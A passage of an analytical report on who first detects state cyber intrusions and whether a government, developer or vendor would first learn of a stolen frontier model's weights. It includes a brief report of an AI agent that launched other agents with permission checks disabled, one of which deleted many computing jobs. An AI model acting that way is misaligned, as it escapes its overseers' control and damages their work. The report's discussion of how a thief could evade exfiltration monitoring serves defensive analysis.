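The filing and the lawyer's letter both date the second warning to 12 December 2023. Bajak's articles put it on 12 January 2024, the day Microsoft found the hackers in its own network. The later date makes it look as if Microsoft's discovery led to the warning.

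Microsoft is still a plausible source because it hosted HPE's email and was tracking the group. If Microsoft gave the warning, it spotted these hackers in a customer's mailboxes a month before it spotted them in its own. A security company or an intelligence agency could also have warned HPE. HPE said it had notified law enforcement, which is weak evidence that the police weren't the source. HPE told CRN (*HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack*) that it couldn't say whether its break-in and Microsoft's were linked.

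### When governments heard

The public record gives only a latest possible date for most of these cases.

| Case | Who recognised it | Time the hackers had | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora | Google, mid-December 2009 | Not public | By 12 January 2010 |
| Exchange | Volexity, January 2021 | Less than four weeks | By 2 March 2021 |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Microsoft, 12 January 2024 | About seven weeks | By 19 January 2024 |
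| Midnight Blizzard at HPE | Unnamed party, June and December 2023 | Weeks for the files; about seven months for the email | By 24 January 2024 |
| BRICKSTORM | Mandiant, from March 2025 | 393 days on average | By 24 September 2025 |
| SharePoint | Eye Security and Sophos, 18 July 2025 | Up to eleven days | Within about a day of the alert |

The SharePoint date is based on Eye Security's statement that it contacted victims and their governments' response teams before publishing, which DIVD dates to 19 July. Google and Eye Security both warned governments, whereas in Littleton's case the warning came from the FBI. Outside the HPE case, no public evidence suggests that a government tipped off the company that made the discovery. A secret tip is possible, but Volexity, Eye Security and Microsoft all describe evidence from networks they were already monitoring, which would have been enough to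 detect the intrusions without one.

### What vendors miss

Which intrusions a security company can detect depends on who its customers are. On the same July day, Sophos had several SharePoint victims among its customers and Eye Security had one. Even a company with excellent analysts would have had nothing to investigate if none of its customers were victims.

Having more customers doesn't help a vendor much if their equipment keeps no useful records. Edge devices often lack monitoring software and have little storage, and some of the malware on them exists only in memory. Mandiant warns that investigators may find too little evidence even to confirm that an attacker was there. This is probably why the BRICKSTORM hackers went undetected for so much longer than those on Exchange and SharePoint servers, which produced odd traffic or alerts that someone was watching.

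A vendor may also keep quiet because news of a flaw can drive customers away, and news of a break-in at the vendor itself can do more harm. In March 2024 Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of making misleading statements to obscure the truth about its breaches. Tenable sold security products, so Yoran had an interest too, but Microsoft's long delay in correcting its account of the Storm-0558 key gives his complaint some support.

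The eight weeks before the Exchange patch are less clearly a case of commercial delay. Writing and testing a fix takes time, and announcing the flaws without one would have shown other hackers where to look. But ESET saw other groups using the flaws from 28 February, two days before the patch, so secrecy was no longer working. Microsoft could perhaps have warned its most exposed customers privately before then, though the warning might have leaked.

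Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise their discoveries, because a famous one attracts clients. Three days after its first SharePoint alert, Eye Security announced in a press release, *SharePoint under siege* (2025), that its team had been the first to identify a critical "zero-day", a flaw that hackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Eight days later the company withdrew the term because it had concluded that the attacks it saw used flaws Microsoft had patched on 8 July, and that servers with the patch should have been safe from them. The mistake was embarrassing, but a fast warning with one wrong detail probably still helped the victims more than a fully accurate one would have a week later.

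This incentive is strongest when the fault lies in somebody else's product. Eye Security could promote itself by reporting a hole in SharePoint, but Microsoft had little reason to publicise the presence of Russian hackers in its executives' email. Disclosure rules can partly make up for a weak incentive. In December 2023 the SEC began requiring listed companies to report serious breaches within four business days of deciding that they matter to investors. HPE hadn't found that its breach met that test, but said it disclosed it partly to comply with the spirit of the rule. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told CRN that such filings could bury important incidents in "white noise". He may be right about the number of filings, but without HPE's the public might never have learned that someone had warned the company twice.

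## What do the statistics show, and what do they leave out?

In 2025, 52% of the organisations whose break-ins Mandiant investigated had found the first evidence themselves. Another 34% first learned of the break-in from an outside organisation, and 14% from the attacker. These are probably the best public figures on who detects intrusions, but they combine espionage with crime, and government warnings with company ones. Government agencies also publish counts of the warnings they send, but those counts have different gaps. No published statistic shows how often a government learns of a state intrusion before the victim does.

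### Mandiant's figures

Mandiant calls a detection internal when an organisation discovers the intrusion itself, for example through an alert from its own security equipment or a report from a staff member. It also gives separate figures for ransomware, which accounted for 13% of its 2025 investigations.

| Investigations | Victim found it | Outside organisation told the victim | Attacker told the victim |
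|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 2025, all | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| 2025, ransomware | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| 2025, everything else | 53% | 37% | 10% |

When Mandiant announced its 2025 results, it interpreted the nine-point rise in the share of intrusions that victims detected themselves as a sign that organisations were getting better at monitoring their own networks. The longer series gives this only modest support. The share was 6% in 2011, reached 62% in 2017, fell to 37% in 2022 and has since partly recovered. The improvement since 2011 is large, but most of it had happened by 2017.

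The regional figures vary even more. In one year, the share of intrusions that victims detected themselves rose from 41% to 60% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from 31% to 49% in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. This is probably because Mandiant had different clients each year, and not very many in some regions, rather than because security teams across whole continents improved that quickly. Mandiant gives its caseload in hours, more than 500,000 in 2025, but its dwell times for Europe, the Middle East and Africa exactly fit a sample of 67 cases, with, for example, 27 intrusions detected within a week and 13 more within a month. If the sample was 67 cases, the rise in that region amounts to about 13 cases.

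### Is espionage different?

Mandiant doesn't publish a breakdown of who detected espionage. The closest substitute is the last row of the table, which leaves out ransomware but still includes payment fraud and extortion over stolen data. This is presumably why the attacker told the victim about the intrusion in 10% of those cases.

The overall share of intrusions that victims detected themselves, 52%, is consistent with almost any share for espionage. Espionage groups were 16% of the hacking groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before. That is a share of groups, not of investigations, but suppose espionage also made up 16% of investigations. If espionage victims had detected none of their intrusions, other victims would have had to detect 62% of theirs to produce the overall 52%. If espionage victims had detected every intrusion, other victims would have had to detect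 43%. Both rates are plausible for the other victims.

Dwell times are a better clue. The median across all the 2025 investigations was 14 days: nine when the victim detected the intrusion and 25 when an outsider did. For espionage, it was 122 days. The median for outside warnings rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, the year espionage groups doubled their share, while the median for internal detections barely changed. One would expect this if outsiders were reporting a disproportionate number of the slow espionage cases.

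It is only a clue, because a long intrusion by anyone gives outsiders more time to notice it. North Korean IT workers could account for part of the rise too. They get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and earn money for the North Korean government, and their cases also had a median dwell time of 122 days.

Mandiant counts six North Korean groups as financially motivated, although they steal on behalf of a state. A figure for espionage alone would therefore still omit some state intrusions.

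### Who are the outsiders?

Mandiant's category of outside notifiers combines law enforcement, government response teams, security companies and business partners, and the full edition of its report gives no breakdown. Governments therefore told the victim first in at most 34% of the 2025 cases, or 37% of those without ransomware, and the true share may be much lower.

The internal category probably also includes some detections by vendors, because many organisations pay a security company to monitor their networks. In the SharePoint case, the software that alerted Eye Security was running inside the victim's network, but the analysts were outsiders. Mandiant's definitions don't make clear whether a case like that is internal or external. If it is internal, vendors made some of the detections in the 52%.

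The definitions also leave unclear when an intrusion counts as detected. In the SolarWinds case, the Justice Department itself noticed strange traffic but learned of the backdoor only through FireEye's discovery. An investigator could reasonably record that as either an internal or an external detection.

### How many warnings do governments send?

Government agencies count their own warnings, so their figures at least exclude warnings from companies. The most detailed recent numbers come from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that the agency notified organisations of potential malicious activity more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before. Over 2,200 of these were individual warnings, and collective notices reached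 more than 2,100 other organisations.

More than 1,100 of the warnings drew on secret intelligence that the agency had declassified to share. This is good evidence that governments often have information that the people they warn lack. But the warnings concern potential activity, and the agency says it sends them to prevent incidents, so a company warned about an unpatched server may never have had an intruder.

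The warnings helped victims identify more than 360 incidents, or about one for every twelve notifications. One alert in May 2026, about flaws in the web-hosting software cPanel, went to 340 organisations and led to more than 60 confirmed incidents. In cases like these, the government knew about the flaw and the victim then found the intruder, so it's hard to credit either alone with the detection. The published numbers also don't show how many of the intruders were spies.

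Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports that the agency responded to 1,524 incidents in the same year. The 360 may not all be among the 1,524, so dividing one by the other (about 24%) may not give the share of incidents that the Australian government knew about first. Both totals also presumably include a lot of crime alongside any state intrusions.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* (2026) shows that the agency's warnings rose by almost 80% in a year when incidents affecting national security or systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23. The number of warnings may mostly reflect how much effort the agency puts into sending them. The report is meant to raise awareness of threats, which doesn't particularly require recording who noticed each incident first.

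Britain's figures come closer to isolating state intrusions. The National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and could link about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). However, the total does not distinguish between incidents the centre learned of from its own intelligence, from vendors and from victims asking for help.

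Counting warnings could badly understate what governments detect, judging by an older British figure. Martin reports that in 2023 the centre said it had warned only about 2% of the organisations it detected being attacked. The figure seems to come mainly from work on ransomware, so the proportion for espionage could be very different. It also covers organisations under attack, which were not necessarily breached.

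American counts are no better, because the FBI's tracking data is incomplete and some of the 600 organisations warned about Salt Typhoon were probably never breached.

### Which intrusions are missing?

Mandiant learns about most of the intrusions in its statistics because somebody hires it. A company that finds and removes spies with its own staff may never call Mandiant, which lowers the share of intrusions that victims appear to detect themselves. An intelligence service may detect an intrusion and decide not to tell the victim, who then has no reason to call Mandiant. This lowers the share that outsiders appear to detect. People without access to the unreported cases cannot tell which effect is larger.

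Every count omits the intrusions that nobody has found. Their absence also distorts the dwell times, because dwell time is known only once someone detects the intruder, so the 122-day median covers only spies who were caught. The hackers who used their tools undetected for more than eight years would not have affected any average until someone caught them.

Security companies' reports supply much of the public evidence on individual cases, but they have a bias of their own. They seldom discuss attacks on civil society, such as campaign groups, dissidents and journalists, who can rarely afford expensive security. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, and only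 22 made it their main subject.

Company reports may rarely mention civil society because states rarely attack it. To test this, Maschmeyer and colleagues looked at APT28, a Russian military hacking group whose targets other researchers had counted. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of its phishing campaigns and 36% in another. But only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. The comparison is inexact because it sets a share of targets against a share of reports, but it suggests that the companies were leaving out targeting they could have seen.

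They propose that public reports are largely advertising for private reports and protection services, so companies prefer to write about an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. A former researcher at the security company Kaspersky described the purpose of these reports as a "PR-coup". The independent centres have the opposite bias because they concentrate on civil society.

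Their study measures which victims appear in public reports, not who detected the intrusions. But the same incentives should affect the record of detection, because an intelligence service has no customers to win by announcing a discovery. The Dutch operation in Moscow became public more than three years after it began, and only because anonymous sources talked.

### How publicity can change the tally

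An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that of 100 detected state intrusions, victims detect 40, governments 30 and vendors 30. Then suppose that 50% of the victims' cases become public, 10% of the governments' and 80% of the vendors'.

| Who detected it | Real cases | Share made public | Public cases | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 40 | 50% | 20 | 43% |
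| Governments | 30 | 10% | 3 | 6% |
| Vendors | 30 | 80% | 24 | 51% |
| Total | 100 | | 47 | 100% |

Governments detect 30% of state intrusions, but someone reading the public record would put the figure at about 6%. Vendors detect the same number as governments, but appear to detect eight times as many because their cases are eight times as likely to become public.

Dividing each public count by its publication rate would correct for unpublished cases, but the rates would have to be known accurately, because a small error in a low rate changes the result a lot. Suppose the 20 victim cases and 24 vendor cases still represent 40 and 30 real ones, but nobody knows the rate for governments. If governments publish 30% of their cases, their three public cases represent 10 real ones, and governments detect about 13% of all intrusions. If they publish only 5%, the same three cases represent 60 real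 ones, and their share is about 46%.

The public record probably makes governments look worse at detection than they are, particularly compared with vendors. The size of this bias is less certain, because governments sometimes want publicity and victims also have reasons to hide breaches. Governments have announced that they seized hackers' servers, for example, and Easterly disclosed CISA's early sighting of Salt Typhoon.

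### Twelve cases at three moments

The twelve cases in the table below are well documented, but they are not a random sample. All involve hackers linked to Russia or China, and most of the victims are famous, as expected from the research on commercial reporting. The small utility in Littleton is an exception, but its case is well known partly because a security company published a case study about it.

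Each cell lists the earliest known party and its role, with breached government departments counted as victims. "Warning" means the first time somebody told an organisation of a possible break-in it didn't know about.

| Case | First signal | Recognition | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | Victim: Google or one of its users | Victim: Google | Victim: Google |
| State Department, 2014 | Government: Dutch intelligence | Government: Dutch intelligence | Government: Dutch intelligence |
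| Democratic National Committee, 2015 | Government: source undisclosed | Government: source undisclosed | Government: FBI |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Victim: Justice Department | Victim: FireEye | Victim: FireEye |
| Exchange, 2021 | Vendor: Volexity | Vendor: Volexity | Vendor: Volexity |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Victim: State Department | Victim: State Department, with help | Vendor: Microsoft |
| Littleton, 2023 | Government: FBI, as far as is known | Government: FBI | Government: FBI |
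| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2024 | Victim: Microsoft | Victim: Microsoft | Victim: Microsoft |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Victim: federal agencies, with CISA's hunters | Government: law enforcement | Unclear: Microsoft or the FBI |
| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Unclear | Vendor: Mandiant | Vendor: Mandiant |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Vendor: Eye Security and Sophos | Vendor: Eye Security and Sophos | Vendor: Eye Security |
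| **Victims** | **5** | **4** | **3** |
| **Governments** | **3** | **4** | **3** |
| **Vendors** | **2** | **3** | **4** |
| **Unclear** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

Victims are most often the first to notice signs of an intrusion, but the warning most often comes from a vendor. This is probably because a vendor that works for many organisations is more likely to know who else to tell, as Microsoft did in the Storm-0558 case.

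With so few cases, one debatable classification can change the result. If only the carriers' networks count, Microsoft, a vendor, gets credit for the first signal of Salt Typhoon. If Microsoft's researchers understood what they were seeing before law enforcement did, governments are no longer tied for the lead in recognizing intrusions.

Sorting the detectors by employer would change the first column much more. The Justice Department, the State Department and the agencies where CISA's hunters were working would all count as governments, raising the number of cases in which a government saw the first signal from three to six. But the three added cases were all on federal networks. Of the four cases in which a government recognised the intrusion first, only Salt Typhoon involved large private companies. The others involved a foreign ministry, a political party's committee and a public utility.

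## Would a government be the first to know of a stolen frontier model?

A government might well be the first to know if the thief gets the weights out unnoticed, because the thief holds most of the later evidence. The developer has a better chance of detecting the theft during the copying. A skilled thief could also hide the theft from everyone for a year or more, and no public case shows which of these outcomes is most likely.

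### No confirmed thefts

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by some 30 governments. That still seemed to be true in early December 2026, when press reports on weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described theft only as a possibility.

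A theft enters the public record only if somebody notices it, becomes sure of it and says so. The empty record is therefore consistent with no thefts, or with several that went unnoticed, unconfirmed or undisclosed.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that it behaved like a model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Strangers could recognise the model because the leaker had made it public, which a spy would have no reason to do.

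Outsiders have also broken into AI companies without, as far as anyone has disclosed, taking weights. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported 2023 break-in at OpenAI in which an intruder accessed internal staff messages and learned confidential details of the company's technology. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model.

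The most relevant case for detection happened at Anthropic in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic found out from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and contained the problem within 90 minutes.

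The contractors never reached the weights, and they got in through a vendor's platform, which Anthropic probably monitored less closely than its own clusters. Still, unauthorised people used one of the world's most sensitive models for days or weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from someone else.

### How well the developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security set out five levels of protection. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs and other groups without state backing, but can't reliably stop the skilled government hackers that levels 4 and 5 are meant for.

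On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

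Anthropic's objection is a good reason not to give much weight to whether the company is at level 3 or just below. Outsiders can't easily check who has access to the weights or how well the alarms work. But the finding that Anthropic could not reliably stop a state is more important, and it doesn't depend on RAND. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its protections for weights were not designed to stop state attackers with new attack methods, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the company's August report added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, met that standard.

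*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access. Part of the difficulty is that these measures could slow the work of building models. Anne Neuberger, the former White House adviser, nevertheless thought the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

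RAND's security levels measure how hard it is to steal a model's weights, not how soon someone would notice the theft. A developer that can't keep a state's hackers out might still notice them copying the weights off its network.

### Copying the weights

The developer has its best chance of noticing a theft while the weights are being copied, because they are so large. Anthropic says its weights take up several terabytes, and it limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems so that copying takes longer and is easier to notice.

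Suppose the weights come to two terabytes. Transferring them at a gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, would take about four and a half hours and would stand out on any closely monitored network. At a megabit per second, the transfer would take 185 days, but it would add only about 11 gigabytes a day, which could go unnoticed in ordinary traffic.

But a slow thief has to stay hidden for all 185 days. That is longer than the median espionage case in Mandiant's statistics but less than half the BRICKSTORM average, so it is possible. Still, every extra week gives someone another chance to notice. AI companies also release new models so often that the stolen one might be out of date before the last piece arrived.

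Anthropic has since made both approaches harder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April of that year. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain weights. If a cluster normally sends nothing out, even 11 gigabytes a day stands out. The thief would have to use one of the few permitted routes or change the rules, and changing the rules may leave a record.

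A careful thief would work through a real employee's account and tamper with the logs where possible. An insider could also carry the weights out on a drive, which limits on network traffic would not prevent. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, so an insider acting alone would need to deceive a colleague or get around the rule.

A government is unlikely to see the theft of a frontier model as it happens unless it is already watching the thief or the developer has asked for its help.

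### The cloud supplier's records

A released model usually exists in many places. In February 2026 customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Each cloud supplier can keep records of who opened a storage area, copied a disk or changed a permission. If the thief breaks into the supplier instead of the developer, those may be the only records of the theft.

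The supplier would struggle to tell a theft from a legitimate transfer, because moving an enormous model to a new data centre is normal when demand grows, and only the developer knows whether it asked for the move. Somebody would have to compare the supplier's records with the developer's, much as Microsoft needed to compare the tokens in use with the tokens it had issued.

To the supplier, a thief using the developer's credentials would look like a customer handling its own files. Anthropic tries to make stolen credentials useless by rejecting sensitive requests from outside approved network locations and blocking attempts to save weights to storage it doesn't control. The thief would therefore need to take over an approved machine first, which would give the developer another chance to notice.

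Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, is a special case because it runs in Amazon's secret and top secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. As of February, Anthropic did not monitor how people used these models. If spies stole a copy from those clouds, Amazon or the government would probably notice before Anthropic did. The most capable Claude Gov model was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a thief who wanted Anthropic's best model would have targeted a different one.

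### The thief's own communications and computers

Once a copy of the model has left the developer's network, a government is best placed to detect the theft. The hackers have to tell their superiors that they succeeded, and someone has to pass the file to engineers, who need chips and instructions. An intelligence service that intercepts the relevant messages or has recruited one of these people could learn of the theft at any of these steps. It might even learn of the plan before the theft begins if it is already spying on the attackers, as the Dutch were when they learned of the attack on the State Department.

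The computers needed to run a stolen model are less revealing. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a two-terabyte model. A state that wanted the model to assist its researchers or hackers could run it on a few dozen chips in a building it already owned. Serving the model to millions of people would take far more equipment, but a large data centre looks the same from outside whether its model is stolen or home-made.

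A careful thief would tell few people and avoid naming the source. An intelligence service might then hear that hackers had obtained "the American model" without learning which company had lost it, or whether the hackers had the weights or only research documents.

### Using the stolen model

If the thief sells access to the model, almost anyone might notice. Rival researchers could find the original model's odd phrases, its errors on obscure questions, or a mark the developer hid in its behaviour. The developer would have an advantage because it can run the same questions through the original.

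But the thief can train the model further. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that whoever steals a model can train away its safety measures. The same process could also make the model less like the original.

Even a strong resemblance could have a less serious explanation than theft, such as distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without touching the weights. Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the copying model measurably better at certain risky tasks. Ten thousand transcripts is a small number for a service with millions of users. A government or developer that accused a rival of stealing weights would therefore need more evidence than similar answers.

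A thief who keeps the model private avoids nearly all of this. Some signs might remain, such as a sudden improvement in a state's hacking, but legitimate models are now good enough at hacking that the improvement could have come from one of them.

### The case for the developer

Unlike outsiders, a developer knows where every copy of its model should be, and it controls the machines, accounts and logs. The file is huge and few people have a good reason to move it, so one alarm at the right moment could be enough to reveal a theft. An unreleased model may be even easier to guard because fewer copies exist. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that stealing one is likely no easier than stealing a publicly deployed model, and possibly harder.

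In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the company that developed the stolen model learns of the theft before the US government does. Chinese spies steal a leading American company's best model in early 2027. An AI system that monitors the company's network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who then tell the White House.

The story is plausible, but its thieves choose speed over stealth, which is the easiest kind of theft to notice. It is also a fictional forecast, so although it shows what some well-informed people expected, it is not evidence of how well real alarms work.

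The best public evidence about real monitoring is Anthropic's account of its own failures, which isn't very reassuring. In one case, an employee set an AI agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and nobody was logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company learned about the unmonitored agents because of the deletion, whereas copying a file would cause no such noticeable damage.

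In the other case, a setting that turned off certain safety filters for contractors also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, and no one noticed for eleven months.

Neither Anthropic incident involved spies or model weights, and monitoring AI agents is different from monitoring outbound traffic. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them, since most developers reveal much less. But the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 cases suggest that a victim detects skilled spies first only if it has the right records and someone has worked out what to look for in them. Anthropic's incidents show that a well-funded developer that takes security seriously can lack the right records.

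Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. People who used to run spying operations should be good at guessing how a thief would behave. But they presumably lose access to current secrets when they change jobs, so hiring them won't tell a company which hackers are currently targeting it.

### The case for the government

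The developer's chance to detect a theft comes mostly while the thief is copying the model, which may take only hours or weeks. A government can keep looking for as long as the thief has the model, because the copy has to be stored somewhere and the people working on it talk to each other. If the thief never sells the model, spying on the thief may be the only way left to discover the theft.

Governments also have information that developers lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives classified threat intelligence as an example, and Rosen wants the American government to share more of it. A frontier model would be unusually attractive to steal, so an intelligence service has good reason to make detecting such a theft a high priority, and a higher one than the intrusion the FBI detected at a small electricity company in Massachusetts.

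*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and co-authors, considers three scenarios, one of which is a foreign actor stealing the weights of a powerful model. It examines how well the American government could detect, prevent and respond to such a theft, and identifies gaps. Assessing this scenario specifically is the right approach, because a government that can spy on hackers may not recognise that a particular file is a frontier model.

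The main weakness in the case for the government is that it has to be watching the right people. The Dutch had excellent access to one Russian group for a while, but presumably had no comparable access to most others. The number of groups worth watching may also be growing. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced state operations and individuals. If a few researchers from a small firm can break into OpenAI, an intelligence service that follows only established state groups could miss the thief.

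That worry is smaller for the theft most people have in mind, a planned operation by China or Russia against the most valuable model available. An established intelligence service would probably be involved, and America and its allies spend a lot of money watching those services. But such a service would also be the most careful to keep the theft secret.

### The case for a vendor

The developer's cloud suppliers are the obvious candidates to detect a theft first. They hold copies of the weights, employ large security teams and can see suspicious logins across thousands of customers. A supplier might learn to recognise a group from an attack on another customer or on itself, as Microsoft did with Midnight Blizzard, and then find the same group in the developer's account.

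A security company could come across the theft by accident. Hackers often move stolen files through other people's machines, so an investigator called to a break-in at a university might find part of an enormous file that the university never owned. The investigator could take a while to work out what it was.

A third possibility, which hardly existed a few years ago, is that another AI company could be the first outsider to know. Hackers now use commercial AI models, whose makers watch for misuse. Anthropic says that it disrupts such operations when it finds them and shares intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. The Hacktron researchers used an Anthropic model against OpenAI, so Anthropic's systems may have held evidence of the break-in while it was happening.

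A careful thief who uses AI in the attack can avoid the AI vendor's monitoring by running an openly available model on private machines. Most vendors also can't see the systems where model weights are stored, so any vendor other than a cloud supplier would need some luck to detect the theft first.

### The case for nobody

The theft of a model's weights could go undetected even longer than the theft of Microsoft's signing key, which was discovered only because the thief used the key. If the developer doesn't notice the copying, the evidence starts to disappear as logs expire, and a thief who has left the network leaves no new evidence there.

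The thief also has a strong reason to keep quiet. A developer that learns of a theft will search its network and tighten its security, and the thief may lose access to the next, better model. A state that has stolen one model should therefore be willing to give up some uses of that model, such as selling it, to protect its chance of stealing another.

The absence of a similar Chinese model is weak evidence that a lab's models haven't been stolen. Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, has described a lab that concluded its models were safe because it had seen none. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that China has stolen its model and that, if so, there is a 10% chance a recognisable copy will appear in public within a year. After a year without one, the chance of theft has fallen only to about 18%.

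The lab's reasoning would be sound if thieves usually revealed what they had stolen. If a stolen model had a 90% chance of appearing within a year, a year without a copy would reduce the probability of theft to about 2%. So the lab was assuming, perhaps without realising it, that China would steal the model in order to release it. A commercial pirate would do that, but a state can benefit greatly from using a model in secret.

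### A race between three detectors

A simple model can show how these answers fit together. Its inputs are all invented, because there are no known thefts to estimate them from, so the model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter but not for prediction.

Suppose a thief has just copied a model. The developer, a government and the vendors look for signs of the theft independently, and each has a constant monthly chance of recognising it. Working alone, the developer would take an average of 24 months, the government 36 and the vendors 72.

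Their monthly detection rates are then 1/24, 1/36 and 1/72. Because they work independently, the rates add up:

1/24 + 1/36 + 1/72 = 1/12

The average wait until somebody knows of the theft is therefore 12 months. Each party's chance of being first is its share of the total rate, which is 1/2 for the developer, 1/3 for the government and 1/6 for the vendors.

If the rates are constant, the chance that nobody knows after *t* months is e^(−t/12). After 12 months, it is about 37%.

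The government is the first to discover a third of all thefts, but it does so within a year in only 21% of thefts. The developer is first within that year in 32%, and vendors are first in 11%. The most likely outcome after a year, at 37%, is that no one has noticed the theft.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Developer first | Government first | Vendor first | Nobody knows after 12 months |
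|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 50% | 33% | 17% | 37% |
| Developer takes 48 months | 33% | 44% | 22% | 47% |
| Government takes 18 months | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 26% |
| Everyone takes twice as long | 50% | 33% | 17% | 61% |
| Developer has a 30% chance during the copying and none afterwards | 30% | 47% | 23% | 42% |
| A quarter of thefts leave no usable trace | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 53% |

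In the second row, the government becomes the most likely to detect the theft first because the thief is better at fooling the developer, even though the government is no better at detecting thefts. A rise in the share of thefts that governments detect first could therefore be bad news, since it might mean that developers were missing more of them.

If every party takes twice as long to detect the theft, each party's share of first discoveries stays the same, but the chance that a year passes without any discovery rises from 37% to 61%. Debating who would be first can distract from how long the first discovery would take.

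The fifth row is probably the most realistic of the six about the developer, because the developer's evidence is concentrated in the hours or months of the copying. A constant rate would give the developer as good a chance of detecting the theft in the twentieth month as in the first, which is surely wrong. The 30% chance of detection during the copying is invented, like the other figures, and a developer whose clusters normally send nothing out might do much better. If that chance were above 40%, the developer would again be the most likely to detect the theft first.

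The assumption that each party detects thefts independently is also doubtful, because a careful thief is harder for everyone to catch. If the developer has missed a theft, the others have probably struggled to detect it too. The last row models this crudely by assuming that nobody will ever recognise some thefts. If a quarter of thefts leave no usable trace, the share still secret after five years is about 26%, compared with less than 1% under the original numbers.

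When someone suspects a theft but can't prove it, a year in which nobody finds anything makes it more likely that the theft, if it happened, was untraceable. The chance rises from 25% to about 48%, so another year of looking in the same places is less likely to help.

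## Which way would a warning about a stolen model travel?

If the developer detected the theft, it could warn the government within hours, through a route AI companies have already used for other matters. If an intelligence agency detected it, the agency would warn the developer, but probably more slowly, because it would have a source to protect and might not know which company had lost its model. A cloud supplier could tell the developer almost at once but would find it harder to tell the government. American law permits most of these warnings but requires very few.

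### How warnings have travelled so far

The five cases below show which routes companies and governments have used to pass on warnings, but not how well those routes would work for one about a stolen model, because none of the cases is a successful state intrusion into an AI developer.

| Case | Who noticed | Who heard, and when | Was it an intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff messages, 2023 | Not public | Staff and board, April 2023; the public, July 2024; reportedly not the FBI | Yes, but not known to be a state's |
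| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | Probably Proofpoint, a security company, by May | The public, October 2024 | Attempted, by suspected state hackers |
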